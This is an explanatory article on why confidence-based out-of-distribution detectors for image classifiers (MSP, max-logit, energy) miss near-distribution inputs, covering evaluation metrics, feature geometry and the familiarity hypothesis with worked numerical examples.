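# Why confidence-based detectors miss near-distribution inputs and misread covariate shift

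## What do confidence-based detectors measure, and what is a near or shifted input?

An image classifier assigns every picture to one class on a fixed list. The list has no entry for "something else", so a classifier trained to tell huskies, malamutes and beagles apart will also give a breed to a wolf or a page of handwritten digits. Out-of-distribution detection tries to catch such inputs before anyone acts on the classifier's answer. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD), though authors disagree about which differences between distributions count. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), dates the term to 2017 and traces the idea to older work on classifiers that may decline to answer.

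A detector needs a score that tends to be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. Confidence-based detectors compute this score from the classifier's output alone, which is the easiest source because it requires no second network and no retraining.

### From logits to a score

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a classifier as two functions applied in turn. The bulk of the network turns an image $x$ into a vector of features $h(x)$, the activations of the last hidden layer. The final layer turns those features into one raw score per class, the logit. In the usual linear final layer, the logit for class $k$ is

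$$f_k(x) = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k,$$

where training has set the weights $w_k$ and the offset $b_k$. The softmax function then converts the $K$ logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. Four common scores come from these probabilities and logits. The table gives their values for three invented pictures, with the logits in the order husky, malamute, beagle.

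| Score | Formula | (6, 2, 1) | (3, −1, −2) | (6, 5.9, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | $\max_k p_k$ | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.523 |
| Entropy (lower means more confident) | $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.713 |
| Max-logit score | $\max_k f_k$ | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Energy score | $\log \sum_k e^{f_k}$ | 6.02 | 3.02 | 6.65 |

The logits (3, −1, −2) are each 3 lower than (6, 2, 1), so the gaps between them are the same. Softmax depends only on these gaps, because subtracting 3 from every logit divides the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, $e^3$. MSP and entropy are therefore the same for the two pictures, while the max-logit and energy scores both drop by 3.

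Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, who introduced the energy score to this field, put the relation in one line. In the notation of the table, it reads

$$\log \text{MSP} = \text{max-logit score} - \text{energy score}.$$

The two terms on the right rise and fall together with the general level of the logits, so the subtraction cancels that level out. Their illustration is a pair of real images shown to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One image came from CIFAR-10 and the other from a set of photographed house numbers. The MSPs were 1.0 and 0.99, and the energy scores 11.19 and 7.11. A hand-picked pair proves only that such cases exist. (Liu and colleagues define energy with a minus sign in front, so that familiar inputs have low energy, and then threshold its negative, which is the score in the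 table.)

The last column of the table shows a different weakness of MSP. Suppose the picture is a husky photographed from an angle that makes malamute almost as likely. The picture is in-distribution, yet its MSP falls to 0.523 because two similar classes split the probability. Its highest logit is still 6. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the max-logit score for this reason, with a focus on datasets such as ImageNet-1K, where many of the thousand classes look alike.

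The energy score is always larger than the closely related max-logit score, but by at most $\log K$, which is about 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for a thousand. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) call both scores "magnitude aware" because they respond to the length of the feature vector, and class MSP among the scores that do not. This is slightly too strong, since doubling the logits (6, 2, 1) to (12, 4, 2) raises MSP from 0.976 to 0.9996. However, adding the same amount to every logit leaves MSP unchanged.

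It is not obvious that this common level should carry information about familiarity. The usual training loss depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities, which depend only on the gaps between logits. Liu and colleagues argue that training still tends to raise the energy score on ID data, but no term in the loss requires this, so how well the level tracks familiarity has to be measured.

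### From a score to a flag

A threshold turns any of these scores into a decision. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) treats $x$ as ID if its score $s(x)$ is at least $\tau$, and as OOD if it is lower. With MSP and $\tau = 0.9$, the detector accepts the picture with logits (3, −1, −2) and flags the ambiguous husky. With the max-logit score and $\tau = 4$, it flags the picture and accepts the husky. Developers seldom know in advance which unfamiliar inputs will turn up, so they usually set $\tau$ on ID data alone, at a value that accepts a large share of those inputs.

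A flag lets the system abstain. Without one, the breed that the classifier assigns to a wolf looks like any other output. A food-recognition service can use a flag to reject a selfie, and a self-driving car can use one to hand control back to the driver (both examples are from the survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues). Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues mention a cautious fallback policy as another option. But flagging a familiar input wastes human attention or withholds service, so setting a threshold always means trading missed unfamiliar inputs against false alarms.

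Most of this literature starts from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). Hendrycks and Gimpel wanted to predict whether a classifier's answer is wrong and whether an input comes from a different distribution. They proposed using the maximum softmax probability (MSP) for both tasks because they observed that it tends to be higher on correctly classified examples than on errors or out-of-distribution examples. They tested it on images, text and speech.

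Hendrycks and Gimpel called MSP a "simple baseline" that "can sometimes be surpassed", and they warned against reading softmax probabilities at face value. In one of their tests, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise a predicted class probability of 91%. MSP can still separate such noise from real digits if the digits score higher, because detection depends only on how the scores rank. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score that measures how far the softmax output lies from a uniform distribution, which is entropy up to a sign and a constant, and found its results highly correlated with those of MSP. On some tasks, an added module that used a reconstruction of the input outperformed the baseline, and they hoped others would improve detection further. MSP is still in use ten years later. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, include it among the eighteen detectors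 they test, along with max-logit and energy.

### Near, far and shifted inputs

Suppose the dog classifier was trained on sharp colour photographs and now receives images of a wolf, a page of digits and a blurred husky. The wolf and the digits belong to classes that were absent from training, so any label the classifier gives them will be wrong. This is called semantic shift. The blurred husky is a case of covariate shift, because it looks different from the training photographs but belongs to a known class, and one of the classifier's labels is still correct.

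Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky state both formally. Write $P_{tr}$ for the training distribution over images $x$ and labels $y$, and $P_{te}$ for the distribution at test time. Covariate shift means

$$P_{tr}(x) \neq P_{te}(x) \quad \text{while} \quad P_{tr}(y \mid x) = P_{te}(y \mid x).$$

The mix of images changes, but a given image still has the same correct label. For semantic shift, let $Y_{tr}$ and $Y_{te}$ be the sets of labels in training and at test time. The condition is

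$$Y_{tr} \cap Y_{te} = \emptyset,$$

so that every test class had probability zero in training.

Other authors write semantic shift as a change in the label distribution, $P(Y)$. This is too loose on its own, because $P(Y)$ also changes when a kennel starts breeding mostly beagles, even though no new class appears. *COOkeD* (2025) uses this notation but adds the requirement that new classes appear. Wang, Vaze and Han define semantic shift with the distribution of images held fixed, which doesn't fit the wolf example well because a new class brings new images.

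Even the stricter definition leaves some cases unclear. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky describe a classifier with only two classes, dog and vehicle. If it has in effect learned to tell animals from vehicles, a cat is a new class by name but could equally count as an unusual member of the dog class.

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sort test inputs into four groups along these lines. One of their test beds is a classifier that looks for COVID-19 in chest X-rays, which makes a useful companion to the dogs:

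| Group | Dog classifier | Chest X-ray classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Training ID | A sharp photograph of a husky | Chest X-rays from the Valencia region |
| Covariate-shifted ID | A blurred husky | Chest X-rays from a hospital in Hannover |
| Near-OOD | A wolf | X-rays of bones, CT scans |
| Far-OOD | A page of digits | Handwritten digits, everyday photographs |

The label "covariate-shifted ID" already takes a position on whether the blurred husky is OOD, and not everyone shares it.

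"Near" and "far" have no single definition either. Shin and Kim call an input near when it is visually and semantically close to the known classes, and far when it is semantically distant. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark suite, near-OOD data differ from the ID data only in class, while far-OOD data also look obviously different. By both definitions, a photograph of a wolf is near and a page of digits is far. But similar style can be enough for an input to count as near. In a test bed built on handwritten digits, Yang, Zhou and Liu count pictures of clothing as near because the two collections have similar backgrounds.

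Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) changed the criterion for ImageNet in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the suite's successor. They judged that closeness of meaning is too ambiguous with a thousand diverse classes, so they grouped the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them, labeling the hard ones near-OOD and the easy ones far-OOD. A later finding that detectors do worse on near-OOD data is therefore partly true by construction, at least for the detectors that informed the grouping. Their CIFAR-10 grouping does not have this problem because it is based on what the images show.

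### AUROC and FPR95

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector because a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate when only 1% of inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD). Researchers mostly report two other metrics.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input. Suppose four dogs (ID) have MSPs of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and two wolves (OOD) have MSPs of 0.92 and 0.60. All four dogs score higher than the wolf at 0.60, and two score higher than the wolf at 0.92. The dog therefore scores higher in six of the eight dog-wolf pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Chance gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. In a footnote, Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable, that rates AUROCs in the 90s as excellent, the 80s as good, the 70s as fair and the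 60s as poor.

Unlike AUROC, FPR95 uses a single threshold, set so that 95% of ID inputs pass. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that also pass, so lower is better. For example, with twenty dogs as ID inputs, the threshold is the second-lowest dog score, so nineteen dogs pass. If four out of ten OOD wolves score at least that high, FPR95 is 40%.

AUROC and FPR95 can disagree sharply, because FPR95 depends on the few ID inputs with the lowest scores. If 96 of 100 dogs score above every wolf and the other 4 score below every wolf, AUROC is 96% and FPR95 is 0%. If six more dogs score below every wolf, AUROC falls only to 90%, but FPR95 rises to 100%, because a threshold that admits 95 dogs must now admit every wolf.

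Papers also differ in which group they treat as the positive class. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, use ID inputs, which gives the definition above, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) does the same. Zhang, Yang and colleagues use OOD inputs, so their number is the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the example with ten low-scoring dogs, it would be 10% instead of 100%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

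Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. A threshold that passes 95% of dogs flags 50 in every 1,000. If there is one wolf per 1,000 dogs, a detector that catches every wolf at that threshold still raises 50 false alarms for each correct one. Because AUROC is less suitable when one group far outnumbers the other, Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the proportions in the test set.

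## Why do these scores work on very different inputs?

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports that softmax confidence had reached AUROCs between 75% and 99% in published results on detecting unfamiliar inputs, well above chance, and that methods designed for this task typically added only one to five points. Ordinary classifier training does not require this result. It raises the probability of the correct class on each training image, and the loss contains no unfamiliar images and no term that rewards low confidence on them, so a dog classifier could be as confident about a page of digits as about a husky. Many researchers concluded that softmax confidence could not reveal unfamiliarity at all, and the paper sets a page of such statements from papers and talks beside the published results.

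### Confidence under magnification

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) contains a theorem that gave reason to expect these scores to fail on very different inputs. The theorem concerns networks built from ReLU units, which output $\max(0, t)$ for an incoming value $t$. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $f(x) = Vx + a$.

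Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, which moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that has left one cannot re-enter it. There are finitely many of them, so beyond some $\alpha$ the line stays in a single region for good. From there on, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $j$ is

$$\alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j),$$

where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V$. The first term grows with $\alpha$ and the second stays fixed. Softmax depends only on the gaps, so for almost every $x$

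$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \max_k p_k(\alpha x) = 1.$$

The proof requires that no two rows of $V$ are identical, because the logits of two such classes could remain equal however far the input is scaled. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak, and ordinary training seems unlikely to violate it.

Confidence rises quickly as the input is magnified. Suppose there are ten classes, the top logit leads each of the others by 0.5, and the constants are negligible. The confidence is then 0.15. Magnifying the input tenfold widens the lead to 5 and raises the confidence to 0.94, and magnifying it twentyfold raises the confidence to 0.9996. Dividing all logits by a fixed number, a common remedy for overconfidence, only means that the input must be magnified further to reach the same confidence. The softmax function is not the cause, because Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis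 function networks, whose units respond only near stored training points, drift towards equal probabilities for all classes as the input moves away from those points.

### Where a detector flags an input

Pearce and colleagues looked for an explanation in the feature space where the final layer separates the classes. An MSP detector whose threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs flags an input when its softmax confidence is lower than that of 95% of the training data. With two classes and opposite weight vectors, the flagged features fill a slab around the decision boundary, bounded by two parallel planes. With more classes, slabs run along all the boundaries and merge where the boundaries meet.

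The training classes form clusters on either side of these slabs, so MSP can flag an unfamiliar input only if its features fall between the clusters. If they fall beyond a cluster, further from the boundary, the input will score as more familiar than the training data. A detector that estimated the density of training features around an input could flag both cases. Pearce and colleagues found two tendencies of trained networks that help to place unfamiliar inputs between the clusters.

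One is the spacing of the class directions. The training loss falls when each class forms a tight cluster as far as possible from the others. Pearce and colleagues proved, for equally common classes with Gaussian clusters at a fixed distance from the origin, that a regularised version of the loss is lowest when the weight vectors have equal length and every pair makes the same angle. Each cluster then lies along its own class's weight vector, and the offsets $b_k$ are zero. The angle follows from the fact that evenly spread vectors cancel out. For $K$ weight vectors of length one,

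$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_{k} w_k \Big\rVert^2 = K + K(K-1)\cos\theta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{-1}{K-1}.$$

That is 120 degrees for three classes, about 96 for ten and almost exactly 90 for a thousand.

Pearce and colleagues found that real networks of several architectures come fairly close to the predicted geometry, with small offsets, weight vectors of similar length, and angles near the predicted value. In networks with many classes, however, the weight vectors of related classes, such as dog breeds, pointed in more similar directions because the classes shared features. Other researchers call the predicted geometry neural collapse. According to *MahaVar* (2026), complete collapse requires training long after the training error has reached zero, but the trend appears earlier and across many architectures. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites later theoretical work confirming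 that this geometry is a global minimum of the usual loss under mild conditions.

Even spacing leaves wide gaps between the weight vectors, where unfamiliar inputs can fall. It also means that turning a feature vector away from the nearest weight vector always lowers confidence. Pearce and colleagues proved this for two and three classes, and argued it for large numbers of classes by treating the weight vectors as perpendicular. With uneven spacing, turning away can raise confidence, which they illustrate with three weight vectors pointing up, left and right. A feature vector of length one that points right gets a confidence of 0.665. Tilting it downwards, so that its cosine with the nearest weight vector drops from 1 to about 0.9, raises the confidence to 0.70, because the tilt lowers the logit of the "up" class more than that of the "right" class.

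To test whether spacing matters in practice, they froze the final-layer weights of a small convolutional network in various arrangements and trained the rest on three classes of handwritten digits. Pictures of clothing served as OOD inputs. Only the evenly spaced weights, and weights left free to train, gave high AUROCs. Better classification cannot explain the difference, since every arrangement gave about 99.5% accuracy on the digits. The experiment is small, though, with three classes, one kind of OOD input and three runs per arrangement.

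### The network as a filter

Well-spaced class directions alone do not stop a classifier from being confident about inputs far from its training data. Pearce and colleagues also trained a classifier on points in a plane, and it was highly confident about distant points even though it too had learned well-spaced directions. They attribute the digit classifier's lower confidence on such inputs to what happens before the final layer.

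The early layers of an image network respond to generic patterns, and the later ones to patterns that help tell the training classes apart. The network tends to discard information that does not help with the task. A convolutional unit gives its strongest output when the input pattern matches its weights. A page of digits has no muzzle, ears or fur, so it should leave most of a dog classifier's late units weakly active, which makes the feature vector short. The few patterns that do match will seldom form a combination typical of one breed, so the vector will not align closely with any class direction.

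Pearce and colleagues measured both quantities in larger networks trained on five image collections, and both tended to be lower for inputs from the other collections. *DAVIS* (2026) reports a similar pattern within single feature dimensions. In most of them, the mean, spread and maximum of the activations were higher for ID inputs. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) suggests that familiar features are long because training pushes them towards widely separated positions that short vectors cannot reach.

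A more literal test of the filter used digits shrunk to 9 × 9 pixels, each either black or white. There are $2^{81}$ possible images of this kind, about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$. Pearce and colleagues drew $2^{27}$ of them at random, about 134 million, and for each class selected the five on which a digit classifier was most confident. These images were noisy but contained recognisable traces of the right digit. This judgement was made by eye and covers only the top-ranked images, so it does not show that confidence was low on all the rest. But if confidence were unrelated to resemblance to the training data, these images should have looked like any other noise.

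The filter also seems to improve with depth. Pearce and colleagues trained networks on either digits or clothing and used the other collection as OOD data. As they added layers, accuracy soon levelled off while AUROC kept improving.

### Length, angle and confidence

The two tendencies fit into one formula. With zero offsets, each logit is a product of three factors:

$$f_k(x) = \lVert w_k \rVert \, \lVert h(x) \rVert \cos\theta_k,$$

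where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the features and the weight vector of class $k$. Write $r$ for the feature length $\lVert h(x) \rVert$ and $c$ for the largest of the $K$ cosines. Pearce and colleagues make two simplifying assumptions. The weight vectors are evenly spaced and equally long, so their common length can be set to one without changing how inputs rank. And the cosine with every class except the nearest is $-1/(K-1)$, as it would be for a feature vector pointing exactly along its class direction. The top logit is then $rc$ and each of the others is $-r/(K-1)$. Putting these into the softmax gives

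$$\text{MSP} = \frac{e^{rc}}{e^{rc} + (K-1)\,e^{-r/(K-1)}} = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\!\left(-r\left(\frac{1}{K-1} + c\right)\right)}.$$

The length $r$ represents how strongly the input shows features of the training classes, and $c$ represents how closely their combination resembles one class. Lowering either lowers the confidence. The table applies the formula to a ten-class classifier, with values of $r$ and $c$ chosen for illustration.

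| Input | $r$ | $c$ | Max-logit score | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.9998 |
| Far | 4 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 0.46 |
| Near | 9 | 0.85 | 7.65 | 0.998 |

The far input scores low because its features are both short and badly aligned. Short features alone ($r = 4$, $c = 0.95$) would still give a confidence of 0.89, and poor alignment alone ($r = 10$, $c = 0.40$) would give 0.95. The near input's features are only slightly shorter and slightly less aligned, so its confidence hardly changes.

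The second assumption is inaccurate for the far input. Evenly spaced weight vectors sum to zero, so the ten cosines must also sum to zero. If the largest is 0.40, the other nine average −0.044, whereas the formula uses −0.111. Correcting this lowers the far input's confidence to at most 0.40 and leaves the other two rows unchanged to the precision shown. The formula therefore slightly understates how well MSP separates far inputs.

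The same cancellation affects the max-logit and energy scores. If the weight vectors sum to zero and the offsets are zero, the logits of every input also sum to zero. Two inputs then cannot have the same gaps between logits but different overall levels, so the invented logits (6, 2, 1) and (3, −1, −2) could not both occur. In such a network, a high max-logit score means that the top class has a wide lead over the average class, and it comes from long, well-aligned features. That would explain why a score that depends on the level of the logits can track familiarity even though the training loss does not depend on that level.

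The length of the feature vector seems to matter more for some tasks than others. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that on simple datasets such as CIFAR-10, the vector's direction is often enough to separate the classes, and very large lengths mainly add overconfident noise. On ImageNet, where images within a class vary far more, length also carries useful information.

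### What becomes of the theorem

Hein and colleagues' result is a special case of the formula. In a ReLU network, multiplying the input by $\alpha$ multiplies the features by roughly the same factor and leaves their direction almost unchanged. As $r$ grows without limit, the exponential goes to zero and the confidence tends to one, even for a mediocre $c$. The apparent contradiction arises because "far" can describe both a magnified input, which has very large features, and a page of digits shown to a dog classifier, which has small ones.

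Unfamiliar photographs also do not arise through magnification. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so nobody can brighten a picture indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images. Pearce and colleagues argue that plots of two-dimensional classifiers have misled people about this. Two-dimensional data has no features to extract. The obvious way to make an outlier is to move a training point outwards, which is the case in which confidence grows.

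However, a bounded range only removes the guarantee of high confidence. Confident mistakes are still possible, and Hein and colleagues found them easily. They multiplied the pixel values of uniform noise images by the smallest factor that produced 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. When they clipped the scaled noise back into the valid range, normally trained networks still gave more than 95% confidence in at least about 99% of cases. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets nearly nine tenths of the pixel values to full brightness, so the images look odd, but they are still valid image files.

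On untuned, smoothed noise images, the digit classifier's average confidence was 0.46, against 0.99 on real digits. The gap was much smaller for the CIFAR-10 classifier, which averaged 0.83 on noise and 0.95 on its own test images. When Hein and colleagues adjusted the noise images within the valid range to raise the confidence, it reached almost exactly 1 for all their normally trained networks. Pearce and colleagues limit their explanation to inputs not crafted to fool the classifier, and these results show that the limit is needed.

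As $r$ shrinks to zero, the formula gives every class a confidence of $1/K$. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions often moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. They observed this across eight datasets, in both convolutional networks and transformers. The constant was close to the best single prediction one could make from the training labels without seeing the input. For a classifier with equally common classes, that prediction is $1/K$ for each class.

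The drift has exceptions. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) describes a "Simplicity Paradox", in which models can fail to detect simple geometric structures, and attributes it to collapsed feature geometry that compresses away the relevant signal. *Beyond the Class Subspace* likewise cites evidence that representations close to neural collapse make OOD inputs harder to separate. These claims seem to conflict with Pearce and colleagues' account, in which tight, evenly spaced clusters are ideal. Both could be right if even spacing helps but extreme tightness discards information that a detector could have used. The frozen-weights experiment varied only the spacing, so it cannot show whether extreme tightness has this effect.

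### Missing features instead of new ones

If the network is a filter for the features of known classes, a low score indicates that those features are missing, not that the network has detected anything new. Dietterich and Guyer stated this explicitly in 2022 as the familiarity hypothesis. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023) summarises their position as a claim that familiarity-based detection is an inevitable consequence of learning representations from normal data.

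Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and compared its features on known and unseen classes. An image from a known class had about ten features with activations above 1, compared with about six for an image from an unseen class. The count was also lower for unseen classes at every other threshold except the very lowest.

A lower count could have come from the background, so they looked for features that depend on the object itself. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, trains and boats, and blurred the object in each photograph while leaving its surroundings sharp. A feature that weakened under the blur was responding, at least in part, to the object's presence. Then they gave the classifier 857 photographs of seven unseen kinds of object and split the shortfall in each top logit among the types of feature. Features that normally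 respond to a known object and raise its logit accounted for nearly all the variation. In the photograph with the lowest max-logit score, they contributed 6.2 to the shortfall. Features that normally grow stronger when the object is absent, and that lower the logit, contributed 1.1, and the remaining types together contributed less than 0.2.

If, as hypothesized, a detector responds to missing features, hiding a known object should make it look new. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, the AUROC for telling them from unseen ones fell from 67% to 54%, close to chance. Learning a richer set of features should also improve detection. Training on 80 additional CIFAR-100 classes raised the AUROC for ten known against ten unseen classes from 76% to 89%, though images of unseen classes still activated fewer features than images of known ones.

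Another prediction is now weaker evidence for the familiarity hypothesis. Dietterich and Guyer expected the max-logit score to beat the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, adjusted for how much the features normally vary. They reasoned that each logit weighs the features relevant to its class, whereas the distance applies one weighting to all classes. The max-logit score won by a wide margin on all five of their test beds. But *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found a different weakness in the distance. In several modern networks, inputs with short feature vectors get a small distance, so the detector treats them as familiar. Halving the length of OOD inputs' feature vectors made the detector accept every one of them. Rescaling all feature vectors to the same length before computing the distance largely removed the problem. Part of the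 max-logit score's advantage may therefore come from how the two scores treat feature length, which can be explained without the familiarity hypothesis.

Sivaprasad and Fritz tested the hypothesis by adding a measure of novelty to a familiarity score. They used a network whose computation on a given input can be summarised as a single linear map, and measured how poorly that map aligned with the input. A poor match suggests that the input contains something the network did not represent. Adding this measure cut missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult benchmarks, as expected if familiarity alone overlooks new features. The overall gains were modest, with AUROC changing by less than three points on each of eight datasets compared with the strongest earlier method. Their familiarity score was a distance between features, so the result supports the general hypothesis more directly than it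 supports any claim about MSP or max-logit.

A detector of missing features can miss a new object when the expected features are present. Dietterich and Guyer point out that a photograph with one known and one new object should score as familiar, since the known object supplies all the expected features. The new object can also have these features itself, as a wolf has the ears, muzzle and fur that raise a dog classifier's logits. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, calls this high confidence on similar unseen classes the "familiarity trap".

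## Why do they fail on unseen classes that resemble known ones?

A confidence-based detector on a dog classifier can miss a wolf for several reasons. The wolf's picture may produce the same features as a husky's. It may produce those features more strongly than a husky's does, which raises the classifier's confidence above its level on the training data. Or the classifier's confidence may be only moderate, but no lower than it is for dogs whose breed is hard to tell. Pearce and colleagues separated these causes and estimated how much each one reduces detection.

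### Overlap, extrapolation and ambiguity

A network maps many different images to the same feature vector because it keeps mainly the information that helps tell the training classes apart. If a wolf image and a husky image have the same feature vector, they also have the same logits. Changing the score can't fix this feature overlap, because every score computed from features or logits is the same for both images.

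Whether a detector misses an unseen class depends on how closely that class resembles a known one in the features the network has learned, which need not match the resemblance people see. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on three kinds of clothing, including ankle boots, and then showed it handwritten digits. The network consistently placed the digits among the boots, with high confidence.

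In extrapolation, an unseen input's features lie beyond a training cluster, on the side away from the decision boundary. A confidence-based detector then scores a wolf with unusually strong "husky" features as more familiar than most huskies, even though the wolf's features differ from theirs.

Ambiguity among the known classes can lower the detection threshold enough to let unseen classes through. Suppose that 8 of 100 dogs are borderline cases between husky and malamute, with MSPs between 0.50 and 0.60, and the other 92 all score above 0.95. A threshold that accepts 95 dogs must be between 0.50 and 0.60, so a wolf with an MSP of 0.75 passes. Without the borderline dogs, the threshold would be above 0.95 and the detector would flag the wolf. The network is right to assign low confidence to the borderline dogs, but the detector treats low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

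### What each cause costs

Pearce and colleagues measured the losses by training a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on each of five image collections in turn and using the other four as OOD data. They scored every image by the entropy of its softmax output and by the estimated density of the training features around it. They estimated the density by fitting a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, with as many clusters as classes.

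The density score can catch extrapolated inputs, and it can tell a wolf from a borderline dog if their features differ. It cannot catch an input whose features coincide with those of the training data. They therefore divided the shortfall from a perfect AUROC as follows:

$$\text{extrapolation and ambiguity} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{density}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{entropy}},$$

$$\text{feature overlap} = 100 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{density}}.$$

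Extrapolation and ambiguity share one figure because ambiguous training images shrink the region where entropy can flag anything, which has the same effect as a larger extrapolation region. The results, in percentage points of AUROC, were:

| Training data | Entropy AUROC | Density AUROC | Lost to extrapolation and ambiguity | Lost to feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 96.3 | 99.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
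| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 88.7 | 98.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 90.9 | 93.2 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4 | 92.6 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

The 0.7 for CIFAR-10 in the last column of the original table is a misprint for 10.7, since 100 − 89.3 is 10.7 and only that value gives the printed mean of 7.4. The caption also wrongly names "cause 1", softmax saturation, as the dominant failure in ordinary training. Saturation is a numerical problem in which many confidences round to exactly 1. Its share in the table is zero for every ResNet-18, and the paper's text attributes the failure to feature overlap.

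Overlap thus accounts for an average of 7.4 of the 11.6 points lost, or nearly two thirds, but the share varies widely between datasets. Networks trained on handwritten digits or clothing lost most of their points to extrapolation and ambiguity, while the CIFAR-100 network lost 17.5 of its 19.5 points to overlap.

The overlap figure is a remainder, so it also includes any loss from a poor density score. Pearce and colleagues put considerable effort into tuning theirs, but even a perfect density estimate may not make the best use of the features. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, ID values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of ID density scores −2 and 2 as equally unfamiliar, although OOD values are common around 2 and very rare around −2. Its AUROC is 85.5%. Scoring larger values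 as less familiar gives 92.1%, the best possible. The subtraction would therefore attribute 14.5 points to overlap, when overlap accounts for only 7.9. This means the 7.4 figure is more likely too high than too low, and the 4.2 figure is more likely too low than too high.

The shares are also limited evidence about similar classes like wolves and huskies, because most of the twenty pairs combine unrelated collections, such as clothing and house numbers. Handwritten digits and house numbers show the same ten classes, so that pair tests covariate shift. Only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, paired in either direction, come close to a near-OOD test. Networks trained on these two collections lost the most to overlap, as one would expect if similar classes share features, but each of their figures is an average over four OOD collections, three of them unrelated to the training data.

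### Which label, or any label?

Li and colleagues argue that confidence-based detectors fail because detection requires the probability that any known label applies, while softmax probabilities express uncertainty about which known label applies.

The difference is easy to write down. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that image $x$ belongs to some known class, and let $p_k(x)$ be the probability of class $k$ given that it does. Then

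$$P(\text{class } k \mid x) = q(x)\,p_k(x).$$

A classifier trained only on dogs learns to estimate $p_k$, the probability that a picture shows breed $k$ given that it shows one of the training breeds. Its outputs sum to one whatever the value of $q$, the probability that the picture shows any of those breeds, and every training example has $q = 1$. Suppose a picture of a husky has $q = 0.99$, a picture of a wolf has $q = 0.01$, and both have $p_{\text{husky}} = 0.976$. The probability that the picture shows a husky, $q \, p_{\text{husky}}$, is 0.966 for the husky and 0.0098 for the wolf, but the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.976 for both.

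This proves that confidence guarantees nothing about $q$. The two may still be related in practice, and the geometry of trained networks gives some reason to expect that they are. How often confidence fails to track $q$ has to be measured experimentally, and Li and colleagues looked for both unseen classes with low label uncertainty and known images with high label uncertainty.

In one test, a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) classified about 95% of its test images correctly. In a two-dimensional projection, the features of dogs, a class it had not seen, lay almost entirely on top of those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. Fur alone would be enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, and nothing in the training rewarded features that tell cats from dogs.

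Confidence scores are based on logits, which come from the same features as the Mahalanobis distance, so both methods would fail if cats and dogs really overlap in those features. The overlap may not be complete, however. A two-dimensional plot cannot show everything in a ResNet-18's features, and the Mahalanobis distance may give too little weight to a direction in which cats and dogs differ.

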